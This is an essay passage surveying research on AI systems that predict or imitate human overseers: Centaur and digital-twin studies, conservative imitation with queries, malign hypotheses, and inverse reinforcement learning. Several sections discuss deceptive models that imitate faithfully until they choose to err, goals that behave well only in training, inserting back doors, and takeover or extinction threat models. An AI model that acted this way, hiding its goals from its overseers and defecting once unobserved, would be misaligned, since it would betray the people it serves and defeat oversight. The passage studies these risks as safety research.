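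Chess gives a cleaner test of whether a predictor of planners has to plan. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine networks, called Maia, to predict the move a player would make. Each network was trained on about 12 million online games between players of similar strength. The networks predicted the actual move about half the time, while Stockfish, a far stronger player that searches many moves ahead, matched it at most about 40% of the time. Adding search to Maia made its predictions worse, because the search found better moves than the humans had. The games were between amateurs who had minutes to think, so the result fits Taylor's guess that pattern recognition is enough for short stretches of thought, but it is little evidence about two weeks of work.

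### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) reports the largest direct comparison between a general learner and hand-built models of people. The general learner, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it (trained the finished model further on narrower data) on the records of 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. In these experiments, more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices in tasks covering gambling, memory, learning from rewards and other standard subjects. Fine-tuning added new parameters equal to only 0.15% of the original number.

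The researchers held back one participant in ten and had Centaur predict each of those participants' choices from the record up to that point. They compared it with 14 models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment, such as prospect theory for gambles. Averaged over experiments, the log-loss per choice (in natural-log units) was 0.44 for Centaur and 0.56 for the psychologists' models. Centaur therefore gave a typical choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur did better in almost every experiment.

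Llama without fine-tuning scored 0.58, close to the models that specialists had built. Its class therefore already contained a model of people nearly as good as theirs, and training on internet text had given that model a good deal of weight. Llama seems to meet Taylor's condition of a prior that is only somewhat wrong, at least for choices in psychology experiments. The specialists' models lose about 0.17 bits more than Centaur on each choice, which is the sort of steady loss that a misspecified class produces.

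Centaur also did well on some changes to experiments that were not in its training data. One was a new version of the two-step task, which psychologists use to test whether people plan ahead or just repeat whatever was last rewarded. The new version replaced the usual story about spaceships with one about flying carpets, and Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the alternative models did.

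In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) gave Centaur a test of short-term memory, and it recalled as many as 256 digits, where people usually recall about seven. They also got it to report reaction times of a millisecond. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions that tell a participant what the task is, or replaced them with misleading ones. Centaur then predicted answers less well, but still better than the psychologists' models on some tasks. Some of its success must therefore come from regularities in the sequence of answers, such as a person's habit of repeating or switching, rather than from understanding the task.

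These failures of explanation might not matter to a designer who wants only accurate predictions, but *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) raises a problem that does. In the main test, Centaur predicts one choice, sees what the person really chose, and then predicts the next. When Namazova and colleagues had it generate a participant's behaviour by itself, without real choices to correct it along the way, the behaviour differed systematically from that of real people. An act-based agent that often asks its overseer gets this kind of correction, but one that works alone for a long time on its idea of what the overseer would do does not.

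Centaur also has trouble with the kind of judgment an overseer makes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and language models rate the ethics of briefly described actions. When the researchers changed a few words in each description so that its meaning changed a great deal, people's ratings changed much more than those of the models, including Centaur. A predictor with this weakness would give similar ratings to a patch note that says "removes an unneeded safety check" and one that says "removes a needed safety check". Old ratings would not reveal the weakness unless they included such pairs.

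### Predicting one particular person

Centaur predicts what people in an experiment tend to do, but most proposals need a model of one overseer or a small group. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to model individuals. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave a language model the transcript of each interview, and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person would. The model matched the person's answers 69% of the time. People matched their own answers 81% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the model was about 85% as accurate as they were. When it had only a person's age, sex, race and political views, it was 71% as accurate. The model predicted people's behavior in economic games less accurately than their survey answers.

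Two hours of talking to someone raises accuracy from 71% to 85%. That gain is smaller than the headline figure suggests, because much of a person's survey answer is predictable from what most people say. If 80% of reviewers would approve a certain patch, for example, a predictor that always answers "approve" is right about 80% of them without having learned anything about any individual reviewer.

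Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*. They built "digital twins" of American survey participants from their earlier answers to hundreds of questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged about 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The personal data helped distinguish one person from another but hardly improved predictions of a person's exact answer. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's, and were more accurate for participants who were more educated, richer or politically moderate.

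A general learner has learned a lot about people but much less about any particular overseer. For many uses that is enough. Nearly every overseer would object to being killed or to a car painted with poison, and a model of people in general predicts this without any ratings from that overseer. Christiano's argument that a deferring system can start from rough beliefs rests on judgments like these, and the evidence since 2016 favours it. But a learner has to get an overseer's unusual standards from that overseer's own ratings, which is an ordinary problem of learning from a small amount of data.

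Taylor's worry about predictors that are only fairly accurate is hardest to dismiss when the overseer's judgment takes a long time to reach. In all of these studies, people took seconds or minutes to answer. If a system must predict what its overseer would conclude after two weeks of thought, the overseer can check only about 26 predictions a year. Even if all 26 were right, and the cases were typical of those to come, the designers could say with 95% confidence only that the error rate was below about 11%. To show with the same confidence that the system produces a plan for the wrong goal less than once in ten thousand cases, they would need about 30,000 checked predictions without an error. A reviewer who rates a hundred patches a day could check that many within a year, but an overseer who needs two weeks for each would take more than a thousand years.

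## Conservative imitation and the prior weight of the true overseer

A system that acts on its predictions can do harm before anyone checks them. If it merges code on a reviewer's behalf, one wrong prediction can put a back door into a product that millions of people use, and the reviewer's later objection won't undo the damage. The $\log_2(1/w)$ bound allows this, because it limits only the total loss. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm.

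The obvious remedy is to query the overseer whenever a prediction is in doubt. This requires the designer to decide what counts as doubt, and the overseer needs time to answer.

### Acting only where the plausible models agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a learner that imitates a person, whom they call the demonstrator and who plays the part of the overseer here. Earlier theory covered only settings that restart, such as a driving program that gets a new car after every crash. Theirs covers an imitator that gets one continuous life and starts out knowing nothing about the person. It holds prior weights on a finite or countable set of models, each of which gives probabilities for the person's next action. Each decision has four steps:

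1. The learner ranks the models by current weight and keeps those near the top. A model stays if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
3. It picks an action with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than one, and with the probability left over it queries the overseer, who picks the action instead.
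4. After a query, Bayes' rule updates the weights. When the learner acts alone it sees no new evidence about the overseer, so the weights stay as they were.

Suppose three models of a code reviewer remain, and a new patch arrives.

| Model | Current weight | Probability of approving | Probability of rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 8% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 2% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

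With $\alpha = 0.05$, model C drops out because its 2% is less than 5% of the total. The lowest probabilities among the remaining models are 0.8 for approving and 0.1 for rejecting, so the learner queries the reviewer with probability 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.01$, model C stays. The lowest probabilities are then 0.1 and 0.1, and the learner queries with probability 0.8. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the learner more cautious and takes more of the reviewer's time.

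The guarantees require realizability, meaning that the true model of the overseer is in the class. They also require $\alpha$ to be well below that model's prior weight $w$, and Cohen and colleagues recommend a few orders of magnitude below. Koen Holtman gave an example in which $\alpha$ is too large, in a comment on Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the forum post that announced the result. In his example, $10^{10}$ models have equal weight and have all predicted perfectly so far. With $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, the learner keeps only 10,000 of them, so the true model has a one-in-a-million chance of being kept. If it is left out and all the others make the same harmful error at the same moment, the learner makes that error too. With $\alpha = 10^{-11}$, the learner keeps all $10^{10}$ models, and the true model's disagreement triggers a query.

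### What the theorems guarantee

The first guarantee is that the true model probably never drops out. On average, the reciprocal of its posterior weight doesn't rise as data come in. If its prior weight is $w$, the probability that its posterior weight ever falls below $\alpha$ is therefore at most $\alpha/w$. For example, if $\alpha$ is a hundred times smaller than $w$, the true model is never dropped with probability at least 99%.

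The second guarantee is that queries become rare. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of a query at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

The sum is finite, so the query probability must fall to zero, although the learner may keep querying forever at a falling rate. When the learner acts alone, its probabilities also converge to the overseer's.

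The third guarantee limits the probability of unlikely events. While the true model is among those kept, the learner never gives an action more probability than the overseer would, because it uses the lowest probability that any kept model assigns. When the learner queries, the overseer chooses the action. On a single decision, an action is therefore at most $1 + \theta_t$ times as likely as if the overseer had decided. If the reviewer would approve a certain back door one time in a million, the chance of approval is at most two in a million.

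Over many decisions these factors can multiply, and a theorem that Cohen and colleagues call Preserving Unlikeliness limits the result. Let $P$ be the probability of some event over $t$ steps if the overseer made every decision, and let $s$ be the right-hand side of the query bound. For very small $P$, and as long as the true model stays in play, the event's probability under the imitator is at most roughly

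$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln \frac{1}{P}\right)^{3}}.$$

This requires that people and surroundings respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The bound goes to zero as $P$ does, but very slowly. No one had previously shown such convergence for settings that don't restart. Suppose there are two actions and a thousand decisions, the true model starts with half the weight, and $\alpha$ is 0.005. The bound is then informative only for events that the overseer would cause with probability below about one in $10^{43{,}000}$. It shows that safe imitation is possible in principle, but it doesn't give a usable safety margin.

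In practice, the method can do far better than its bounds. Cohen and colleagues simulated an assistant at a travel agency who picks restaurants for three fussy clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The class had about half a million models, and $\alpha$ was $10^{-14}$. In one case, the models still under consideration gave a set of answers probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, so the imitator used 0.11. A client would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with about 12,300 steps per run calling for a recommendation, the imitator made about 490 queries per run and no client quit. With equal starting weights for the models, the theorem's bound for this case is about $2 \times 10^{50}$.

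### Models larger than the overseer

Realizability is hard to satisfy for a learner that models the whole world. The learner is part of the world, so a complete model would have to contain a copy of the learner, including its model of the world. An overseer is a separate, finite system, so the imitator "can just be bigger than the demonstrator", as Cohen puts it. The class of all programs that run in a reasonable time then contains an accurate model of the overseer, if a computer can reproduce a person's behaviour.

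Cohen thinks that modelling the whole world wouldn't be a big problem in theory either, because a learner can model everything outside its own computer, assuming the computer doesn't break. The advantage of modelling a person also shrinks if the person relies on the learner. Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on learning theory, discussed proposals in which people work with imitators as assistants and designers then train new imitators on the combined results. Kosoy said that after enough rounds, the combined system is too complex to simulate exactly.

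Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability is infeasible in many real settings, since a computational model of a person will always be somewhat wrong. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, prove that for some hypothesis classes, if the best hypothesis is wrong on $l$ cases, any learner that makes only finitely many queries must make at least $l$ mistakes. For such a class, if the best model of the reviewer is wrong about twenty patches, a learner can't guarantee fewer than twenty mistakes with a finite number of queries.

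### N hypotheses and N decisions

Even with a realizable class, the number of queries may be impossibly large. In the discussion under Cohen's post, Christiano gave an example with $N$ models of the overseer, one of them true, and $N$ decisions that could each be catastrophic. On each decision, a different model disagrees with all the others. When the true model is the one that disagrees, the wrong models all choose the same catastrophic action. The learner can't tell in advance which model is right to disagree.

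A learner that follows the majority makes only one mistake, on the decision where the true model disagrees with all the others, but that mistake is catastrophic. To rule it out, the learner must query whenever one model disagrees with the rest. Most answers eliminate only that model, so if the true model's disagreement comes near the end, the learner makes $N - 1$ queries.

If all $N$ models have equal prior weight, the true model's weight is $w = 1/N$, and the number of queries the cautious learner makes grows like $1/w$ instead of $\log_2(1/w)$. If $w$ is $2^{-100}$, an ordinary Bayesian predictor loses at most 100 bits more than the true model, while the cautious learner may need $2^{100}$ queries. That is about $10^{30}$, which would take an overseer answering a billion a second some forty trillion years. Christiano suspects that the prior weight of a correct model of a person is below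 $2^{-10^{14}}$.

The difference arises because a mixture averages its models' predictions. A model with a tiny weight barely changes the average, even if its predictions differ from the rest, but it can force the conservative imitator to query. Cohen agreed that the algorithm can't do better than $1/w$ in the worst case. The proven bound is worse, growing like $1/w^4$ when $\alpha$ is set in proportion to $w$. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better rate is possible.

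For a finite class, a slower rate is possible in a simpler setting called *knows what it knows*. The learner must either predict accurately or output "I don't know", and it sees the answer whenever it outputs "I don't know". For $K$ models that predict with probabilities, *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives a learner that does this at most about $K/\varepsilon^2 \times \ln(K/\delta)$ times, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in its probabilities and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. This bound is nearly proportional to the number of models, which is still far from logarithmic.

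Allowing a few mistakes makes an enormous difference. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, study an overseer who behaves predictably and a class of $|H|$ candidates that contains the truth. They prove that a learner allowed $k$ mistakes needs at most

$$(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}$$

queries. For $k = 1$, the learner goes with the majority if fewer than $\sqrt{|H|}$ candidates dissent, and queries otherwise. Each query removes at least $\sqrt{|H|}$ candidates. If the majority is ever wrong, fewer than $\sqrt{|H|}$ remain, and the learner can eliminate those one by one. With $2^{100}$ candidates, a learner allowed one mistake needs at most about two quadrillion queries. If it may make four mistakes, it needs at most about five million, and with nine it needs about ten thousand. A learner allowed a hundred mistakes needs none, since it can always follow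 the majority. Nearly all of the $2^{100}$ queries are the price of ruling out the last few mistakes.

### Early data and malign weight

Cohen replied that the example is unrealistic about early learning, because almost every answer in it rules out only one model. A real early observation, such as a paragraph of text, contradicts at least half of the models that start with more weight than the truth. If every answer removes half of the rivals' weight, a hundred answers raise the true model's weight from $2^{-100}$ to about one half. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest starting the imitator with a long run of queries and treating the resulting weights as the prior.

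The fast phase may end, however, leaving only models that can predict the overseer well. The dangerous ones are malign hypotheses that will each err at some chosen moment. Cohen estimated that the true model's weight at that point would be roughly the ratio of true weight to malign weight in the original prior. The number of remaining queries would then grow with the inverse of that ratio, which Cohen thought manageable. Christiano answered that if safety depends on the fast phase, the theorem should cover it, since it is the step that has to be right.

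Kosoy sketched an algorithm that does cover it, for an overseer who behaves predictably and chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. The designer knows a lower bound $\delta$ on the prior weight of the true model and an upper bound $\epsilon$ on the total prior weight of all malign hypotheses. The learner discards every model with prior weight below $\delta$. For each decision, it computes the total prior weight $p_0$ of the surviving models that predict 0 and the total $p_1$ of those that predict 1. If one total exceeds the other by more than $\epsilon$, or if the other is zero, the learner takes the action with the larger total. Otherwise it queries the overseer and removes the models that were wrong.

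Malign hypotheses can shift the difference between the sums by at most $\epsilon$, so when the learner acts on a larger difference, the other models alone would have chosen the same action. Kosoy assumes that a predictor without malign hypotheses is safe.

In the first phase, the surviving weight is much larger than $\epsilon$, so a query happens only when the two sums are nearly equal. Each answer then removes about half of the weight, so this phase takes about $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ queries. In the second phase, the surviving weight is around $\epsilon$. Each query removes at least one model with a weight of $\delta$ or more, and only about $\epsilon/\delta$ such models can be left, so this phase takes at most about $\epsilon/\delta$ queries. If the true overseer has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, the totals are roughly as follows.

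| Total malign weight | Malign weight ÷ true weight | Queries, first phase | Queries, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{-100}$ | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| $2^{-90}$ | 1,024 | 90 | 1,024 |
| $2^{-80}$ | about 1 million | 80 | about 1 million |
| $2^{-50}$ | about $10^{15}$ | 50 | about $10^{15}$ |

The size of the malign weight relative to the true model's weight now matters much more than how tiny the true model's weight is. Christiano accepted that this ratio determines the number of queries for predictable overseers. For overseers who behave partly at random, he expected about $\epsilon^2/\delta^2$ queries, because a malign hypothesis could then assign probabilities only slightly different from the true ones.

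He thought there was a significant chance, though, that the ratio is $2^{100}$ or more. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits, he would not be surprised if the true model needed 100 bits more than a malign one, a difference of one part in ten billion. He also noted that practical learning methods seem to run one model most of the time, while this algorithm has to compare all the surviving models, which might multiply the computation needed for each prediction by $\epsilon/\delta$. And if many systems stop to query at the same moment, waiting for an answer might be unsafe.

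Cohen had hoped that malign hypotheses would err at the same few important moments, so that one answer would eliminate many of them. Christiano thought that capable ones would avoid erring when a query was likely. If there are a billion of them and the overseer will answer only a billion queries, they can spread their errors over more moments than the overseer can cover. The two agreed that the number of malign hypotheses matters more than the weight of any one, because a single query can expose a malign hypothesis even if it has a thousand times the true model's weight.

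### Whether the true model is simpler

The ratio depends on which programs are shorter. Cohen's best guess was that the true model is simpler than any malign one. To go unnoticed, a malign hypothesis has to compute what the overseer would do and also decide when to do something else. Removing the second part leaves a shorter model that is accurate.

Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it, just as a few lines of code can print a million digits of pi. If people are compressible in this sense, a direct simulation of a person is a long program, and the shortest accurate model is a short program that generates the long one. A malign hypothesis could be short for the same reason. It might contain a reasoner that has a better prior than the designer's and so infers the overseer's behaviour from fewer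 bits.

Cohen's natural answer is that the same reasoner without the part that chooses to err is also an accurate model, and a shorter one. Christiano said most of the difficulty lies in this step. If it always works, the designer can use the simplest model that fits, with no other protection. It might fail if the reasoning can't be separated from the reasoner's goals. And if a malign hypothesis were 100 bits shorter than the true model, padding it with useless bits would give around $2^{100}$ malign hypotheses shorter than the true model.

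Evan Hubinger gave another reason to expect a high ratio. He compared two models that both search for the best action and differ only in their goals. The first pursues the intended goal, which may take many bits to describe. The second pursues a different goal and behaves well in training because that helps it later, which almost any simple goal would lead it to do. Kosoy replied that this depends on the second model being able to tell training from use, and proposed training a predictor only on artificial worlds drawn from the prior, so that the real world would look like one more sample. Hubinger doubted that a system trained that way would be competitive.

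Neither side tested these claims. Comparing program lengths can't settle them either, because changing the programming language can change a program's length by far more than 100 bits. Kosoy expected most such distortions to affect the true and malign hypotheses about equally, while Christiano worried that a malign hypothesis could exploit any gap in a hand-written prior.

### Other assumptions that replace the prior

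Instead of using a prior over programs, Plaut and colleagues assume that similar situations call for similar actions. In their model, a learner observes a situation and either acts or queries a mentor, aiming to maximize the chance of never causing a catastrophe. They first show that without a restriction on the mentor, any learner whose query rate falls to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. This is consistent with the result on conservative imitation, because the worst-case mentor in their proof becomes more complicated as the number of decisions grows, so no fixed prior weight would cover all such mentors.

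They then restrict the mentor to a class that an ordinary learner could learn, and assume what they call local generalization, meaning that an action the mentor took in a nearby situation is almost as safe in this one. Their algorithm learns the mentor's policy and also queries the mentor whenever the situation is far from any in which the mentor took the proposed action. Both the query rate and the added risk of catastrophe then go to zero.

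Christiano's example violates the second assumption, because one decision can be catastrophic however much it resembles the earlier ones. A back door that differs from a harmless patch by one character also violates it, unless the system's similarity measure separates the two. Plaut and colleagues show that some such assumption is necessary, since a learner with no information about how harmful errors are would have to avoid them all. The learner also needs many queries. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million decisions take about 100,000 queries if one number describes each situation, and about 700,000 if ten numbers do.

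Ordinary neural network training raises a further problem because it produces one model rather than a weighted list of rival models. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and querying when they disagree. Hubinger pointed to evidence that networks trained the same way tend to make the same errors, in which case they would also agree when they are wrong.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a related method for models that generate text or images. The method takes $k$ models and assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round it draws an output from a randomly chosen model and averages the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to that average divided by the average over all $k$ models. After $R$ failed rounds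 it abstains. The paper proves that the risk of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average risk of the safest $s$ models, whatever the other models do.

If three of five models each produce a hidden flaw once in a billion outputs, ten rounds raise the risk to at most one in a hundred million. If each round succeeds 40% of the time, the method abstains on fewer than one prompt in a hundred. This guarantee assumes that three of the five models are safe, instead of relying on a prior weight. The method also needs the safe models to give similar probabilities to the same outputs, but Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. Three models that share a flaw from their training still count as unsafe, even if others agree with them.

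### Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that the danger from malign hypotheses is small enough that advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction. Their main argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any person, and an advanced imitator should be a good one.

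Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary. One, from Yudkowsky, builds on the idea that predicting a planner takes planning. The part of the system that decides what to think about next may seek more power, because power helps with most goals. They reply that this part's choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation. The simplest account of their consequences therefore ends when the computation does, and including effects on the outside world would add complexity that no past data support.

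Christiano's argument concerns prior weight most directly. He argues that a predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that an outside intelligence produces its data, copying human behaviour for now in order to influence later predictions. The intelligence would choose which behaviour to copy from a range of important cases. Cohen and Hutter answer that a hypothesis that leaves out the intelligence and draws directly from the same range explains the data equally well and is simpler, since both hypotheses need the same number of bits to pick out the right case. This is Cohen's earlier argument about removing the malign part, and Christiano's objection to it still applies, since the intelligence might work out the range for itself while the direct hypothesis has to specify it.

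Cohen and Hutter attribute the sixth argument to Hubinger and colleagues. It concerns a trained network with a goal-directed part that lets an accurate imitation through during training and interferes afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that a constant could do everything this part does during training, so training should gradually remove it or put its parameters to better use. They say this reply isn't conclusive.

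In a forum discussion of the preprint (Grilo, 2024), one reader objected to the main argument because nobody has data on what people would do if they suddenly had the power to dominate everyone else, and some might well use it. The reader still thought imitation was probably safe because it is unlikely to give AI systems such power. The main argument also doesn't rule out malign hypotheses, which imitate well until they err. Until there is an error or a query, the outcome depends on the hypotheses' weights.

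The weights matter more when reinforcement learning is added on top of an imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes the conservative imitator as a safer base.

### How good the prior has to be

If the overseer can answer 10,000 queries, then by Kosoy's count the malign hypotheses can have at most about 10,000 times the weight of the true model, a difference of about 13 bits. If Christiano is right about overseers who behave partly at random, the limit falls to a factor of about 100, or 7 bits. A learner that only predicts, and can tolerate a loss of 10,000 bits, can start with the true model at a weight of $2^{-10{,}000}$.

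The 13-bit limit applies only to malign rivals. Halving the weight of rivals that are merely wrong takes about one query, much as in ordinary prediction, so the designer doesn't need an accurate prior over everything. But the prior must put the true model no more than 13 bits behind its malign rivals, even though these programs may be a trillion bits long. Designers of capable systems find their priors by trial and error, and they can't measure this gap that way because a malign hypothesis scores as well as the true model on every held-out case before its first error.

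## Inferring what the overseer wants from what the overseer does

An imitator does at best what the overseer would have done. A system that should do better, for instance by producing working software where the overseer would have settled for tidy code, has to know what the overseer wants. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer this by looking for a reward function that explains the overseer's behaviour. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

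Google Maps is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust (2026) know of, according to their *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers inferred from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and route recommendations based on the result improved global route quality by 16–24%. Economists work on the same problem because knowing what people want helps to predict what they will do in new conditions. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data can't show what a lower tax would do. A team of economists used Danes' choices under the high tax to infer what they want from cars, then calculated how they would respond to other taxes.

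A Bayesian version of the method weighs each candidate reward function $R$ by how well it explains the actions $a_i$ that the person took in situations $s_i$:

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R).$$

The last factor is the behavioural model. Suppose a driver takes the coast road on eight trips out of ten and the motorway on the other two. Under Boltzmann rationality, the ratio of 4 to 1 equals $e^{\beta(r_{\text{coast}} - r_{\text{motorway}})}$, so the coast road is worth $1.4/\beta$ points more to the driver. That is 1.4 points if $\beta = 1$ and 14 points if $\beta = 0.1$. If $\beta = -1$, the driver prefers the motorway by 1.4 points but usually picks the road they like less. All three values of $\beta$, with their corresponding reward differences, fit the ten trips equally well.

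People who agree on the formula can still disagree about what it means. In the economists' models, as Rawat and Rust explain, the driver always takes the best option, and the choices look random only because the driver knows things the analyst doesn't, such as being late for a meeting. A model where the driver sometimes makes mistakes gives the same choice probabilities. But if the driver took the motorway by mistake, a helpful navigation system should steer them back to the coast, and if they took it because they were late for a meeting, it should leave them there.

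Some ambiguity about the reward remains even when the behavioural model is right. Suppose points received one step later count for 90% as much. Then giving the driver 9 extra points for any move that ends on the coast road, and taking away 10 on the next step, doesn't change the value of any route. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem that behaviour in one environment never distinguishes reward functions that differ in this way, "regardless of how rich the data is". Watching a driver on enough different road networks can remove this ambiguity if the driver never errs, but it doesn't help if the observer doesn't know how the driver errs.

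### The easy goal inference problem

In Christiano's easy goal inference problem, the learner has a complete table of a person's behaviour, and the remaining difficulty is modelling the person's mistakes. In a narrow task, such as driving from one place to another, people are rational enough for a simple model to work. Christiano doubts that a simple model would work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy. Existing models of mistakes mostly add random noise to a rational agent, but he describes human decisions as the product of a "complicated mess" of interacting processes. He expects that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals would be no easier than completely modelling human behaviour.

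Machine learning can't produce a model of mistakes in the usual way, because it selects models for accuracy, and a model can be accurate without separating mistakes from preferences. Yet Christiano calls the model of mistakes "the main affair" for a system meant to outperform people.

He doesn't expect science to settle the matter either. The most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimizes is something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean when they say what they want. Cognitive science might also conclude that the question isn't well defined.

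### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong put the problem in mathematical form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with a person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They assume that the learner already knows $\pi$ perfectly, so further observation would give it no new information.

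The reviewer who approves tidy patches and rejects all others might want correct code and mistakenly believe that tidiness is a sure sign of it. The table gives the points for approving each of four kinds of patch under five explanations of the reviewer's behavior. Rejecting a patch is always worth 0 points. The last column gives the reviewer's actual total gain, over one patch of each kind, from a system that accepted the explanation and perfectly satisfied the preferences it describes.

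| What the reviewer wants | How the reviewer chooses | Tidy, correct | Tidy, buggy | Untidy, correct | Untidy, buggy | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code (the truth) | Takes tidy patches for correct and untidy ones for buggy, then picks the better option | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Tidy code | Picks the better option | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Untidy code | Picks the worse option | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
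| Nothing | Approves tidy patches regardless of points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 to +2 |
| Buggy code | Takes tidy patches for correct and untidy ones for buggy, then picks the worse option | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −2 |

All five explanations predict every verdict correctly. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that any reward function is consistent with any policy, given a suitable planner. This holds because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy.

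Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function, and a system that relies on it can perform very badly. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. In the example, suppose approving each patch could be worth either +1 or −1. A system that makes a fixed decision on each patch might get all four wrong and lose 4 points. One that flips a coin for each patch loses 2 on average, and no other method has a better worst case.

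### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

No-free-lunch results usually go away when the learner prefers simple hypotheses, as they did for ordinary prediction. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that this preference doesn't help here. Three pairs, which they call degenerate, are easy to build from any policy $\pi$:

- The indifferent pair has a reward function that is always zero and a planner that outputs $\pi$ regardless.
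- The fully rational pair gives 1 point for doing whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the most points.
- The fully anti-rational pair gives −1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the fewest points.

Let $K$ be the length of the shortest program for something. Any compatible pair yields the policy if a program applies the planner to the reward function, which takes a few extra bits, say $b$. Building a degenerate pair from the policy takes a few more, say $a$. So for every compatible pair $(p, R)$, including the true one,

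$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \;\le\; K(\pi) + a \;\le\; K(p,R) + a + b.$$

The degenerate pairs are therefore within $a + b$ bits of the shortest possible explanation. A similar argument shows that reversing the signs in both the true planner and the true reward function gives an explanation of about the same length, in which the overseer wants exactly the opposite. The reviewer in the table who wants buggy code comes from this reversal.

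Suppose the shortest program for a person's behaviour takes a billion bits, a degenerate pair adds 100 bits, and the true pair adds 10,000 because it also specifies which choices are mistakes. The degenerate pair then starts with $2^{9{,}900}$ times the weight of the true one. In ordinary prediction, the true model would catch up once its rival's cumulative log loss was 9,900 bits higher. Here both pairs give every observation the same probability, so the ratio is still $2^{9{,}900}$ after a trillion observations. The $\log_2(1/w)$ bound still holds, and the learner predicts the person very well.

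The result depends on the programming language. Some languages give the true pair a one-bit program, and Mindermann and Armstrong exclude them by requiring a language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. The preprint, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), also considers running time. Penalizing slow programs doesn't remove the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. It doesn't remove the other two degenerate pairs either if the planner can read the reward function's source code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, because each degenerate pair has at least one trivial part. Rohin Shah, introducing a forum post by Armstrong on the result, cautions that the proof is specific to program length and is only suggestive evidence that the methods machine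 learning uses to favour simple models would also fail.

### Whether the true explanation is longer

Mindermann and Armstrong prove that the degenerate pairs are short, but they only conjecture that the true pair is longer. They support the conjecture by pointing to how much detail an account of human bias must contain. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true planner has to get such differences right. Judgments about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person when the order of the questions changes. The shortest program for the behaviour may not settle these disagreements.

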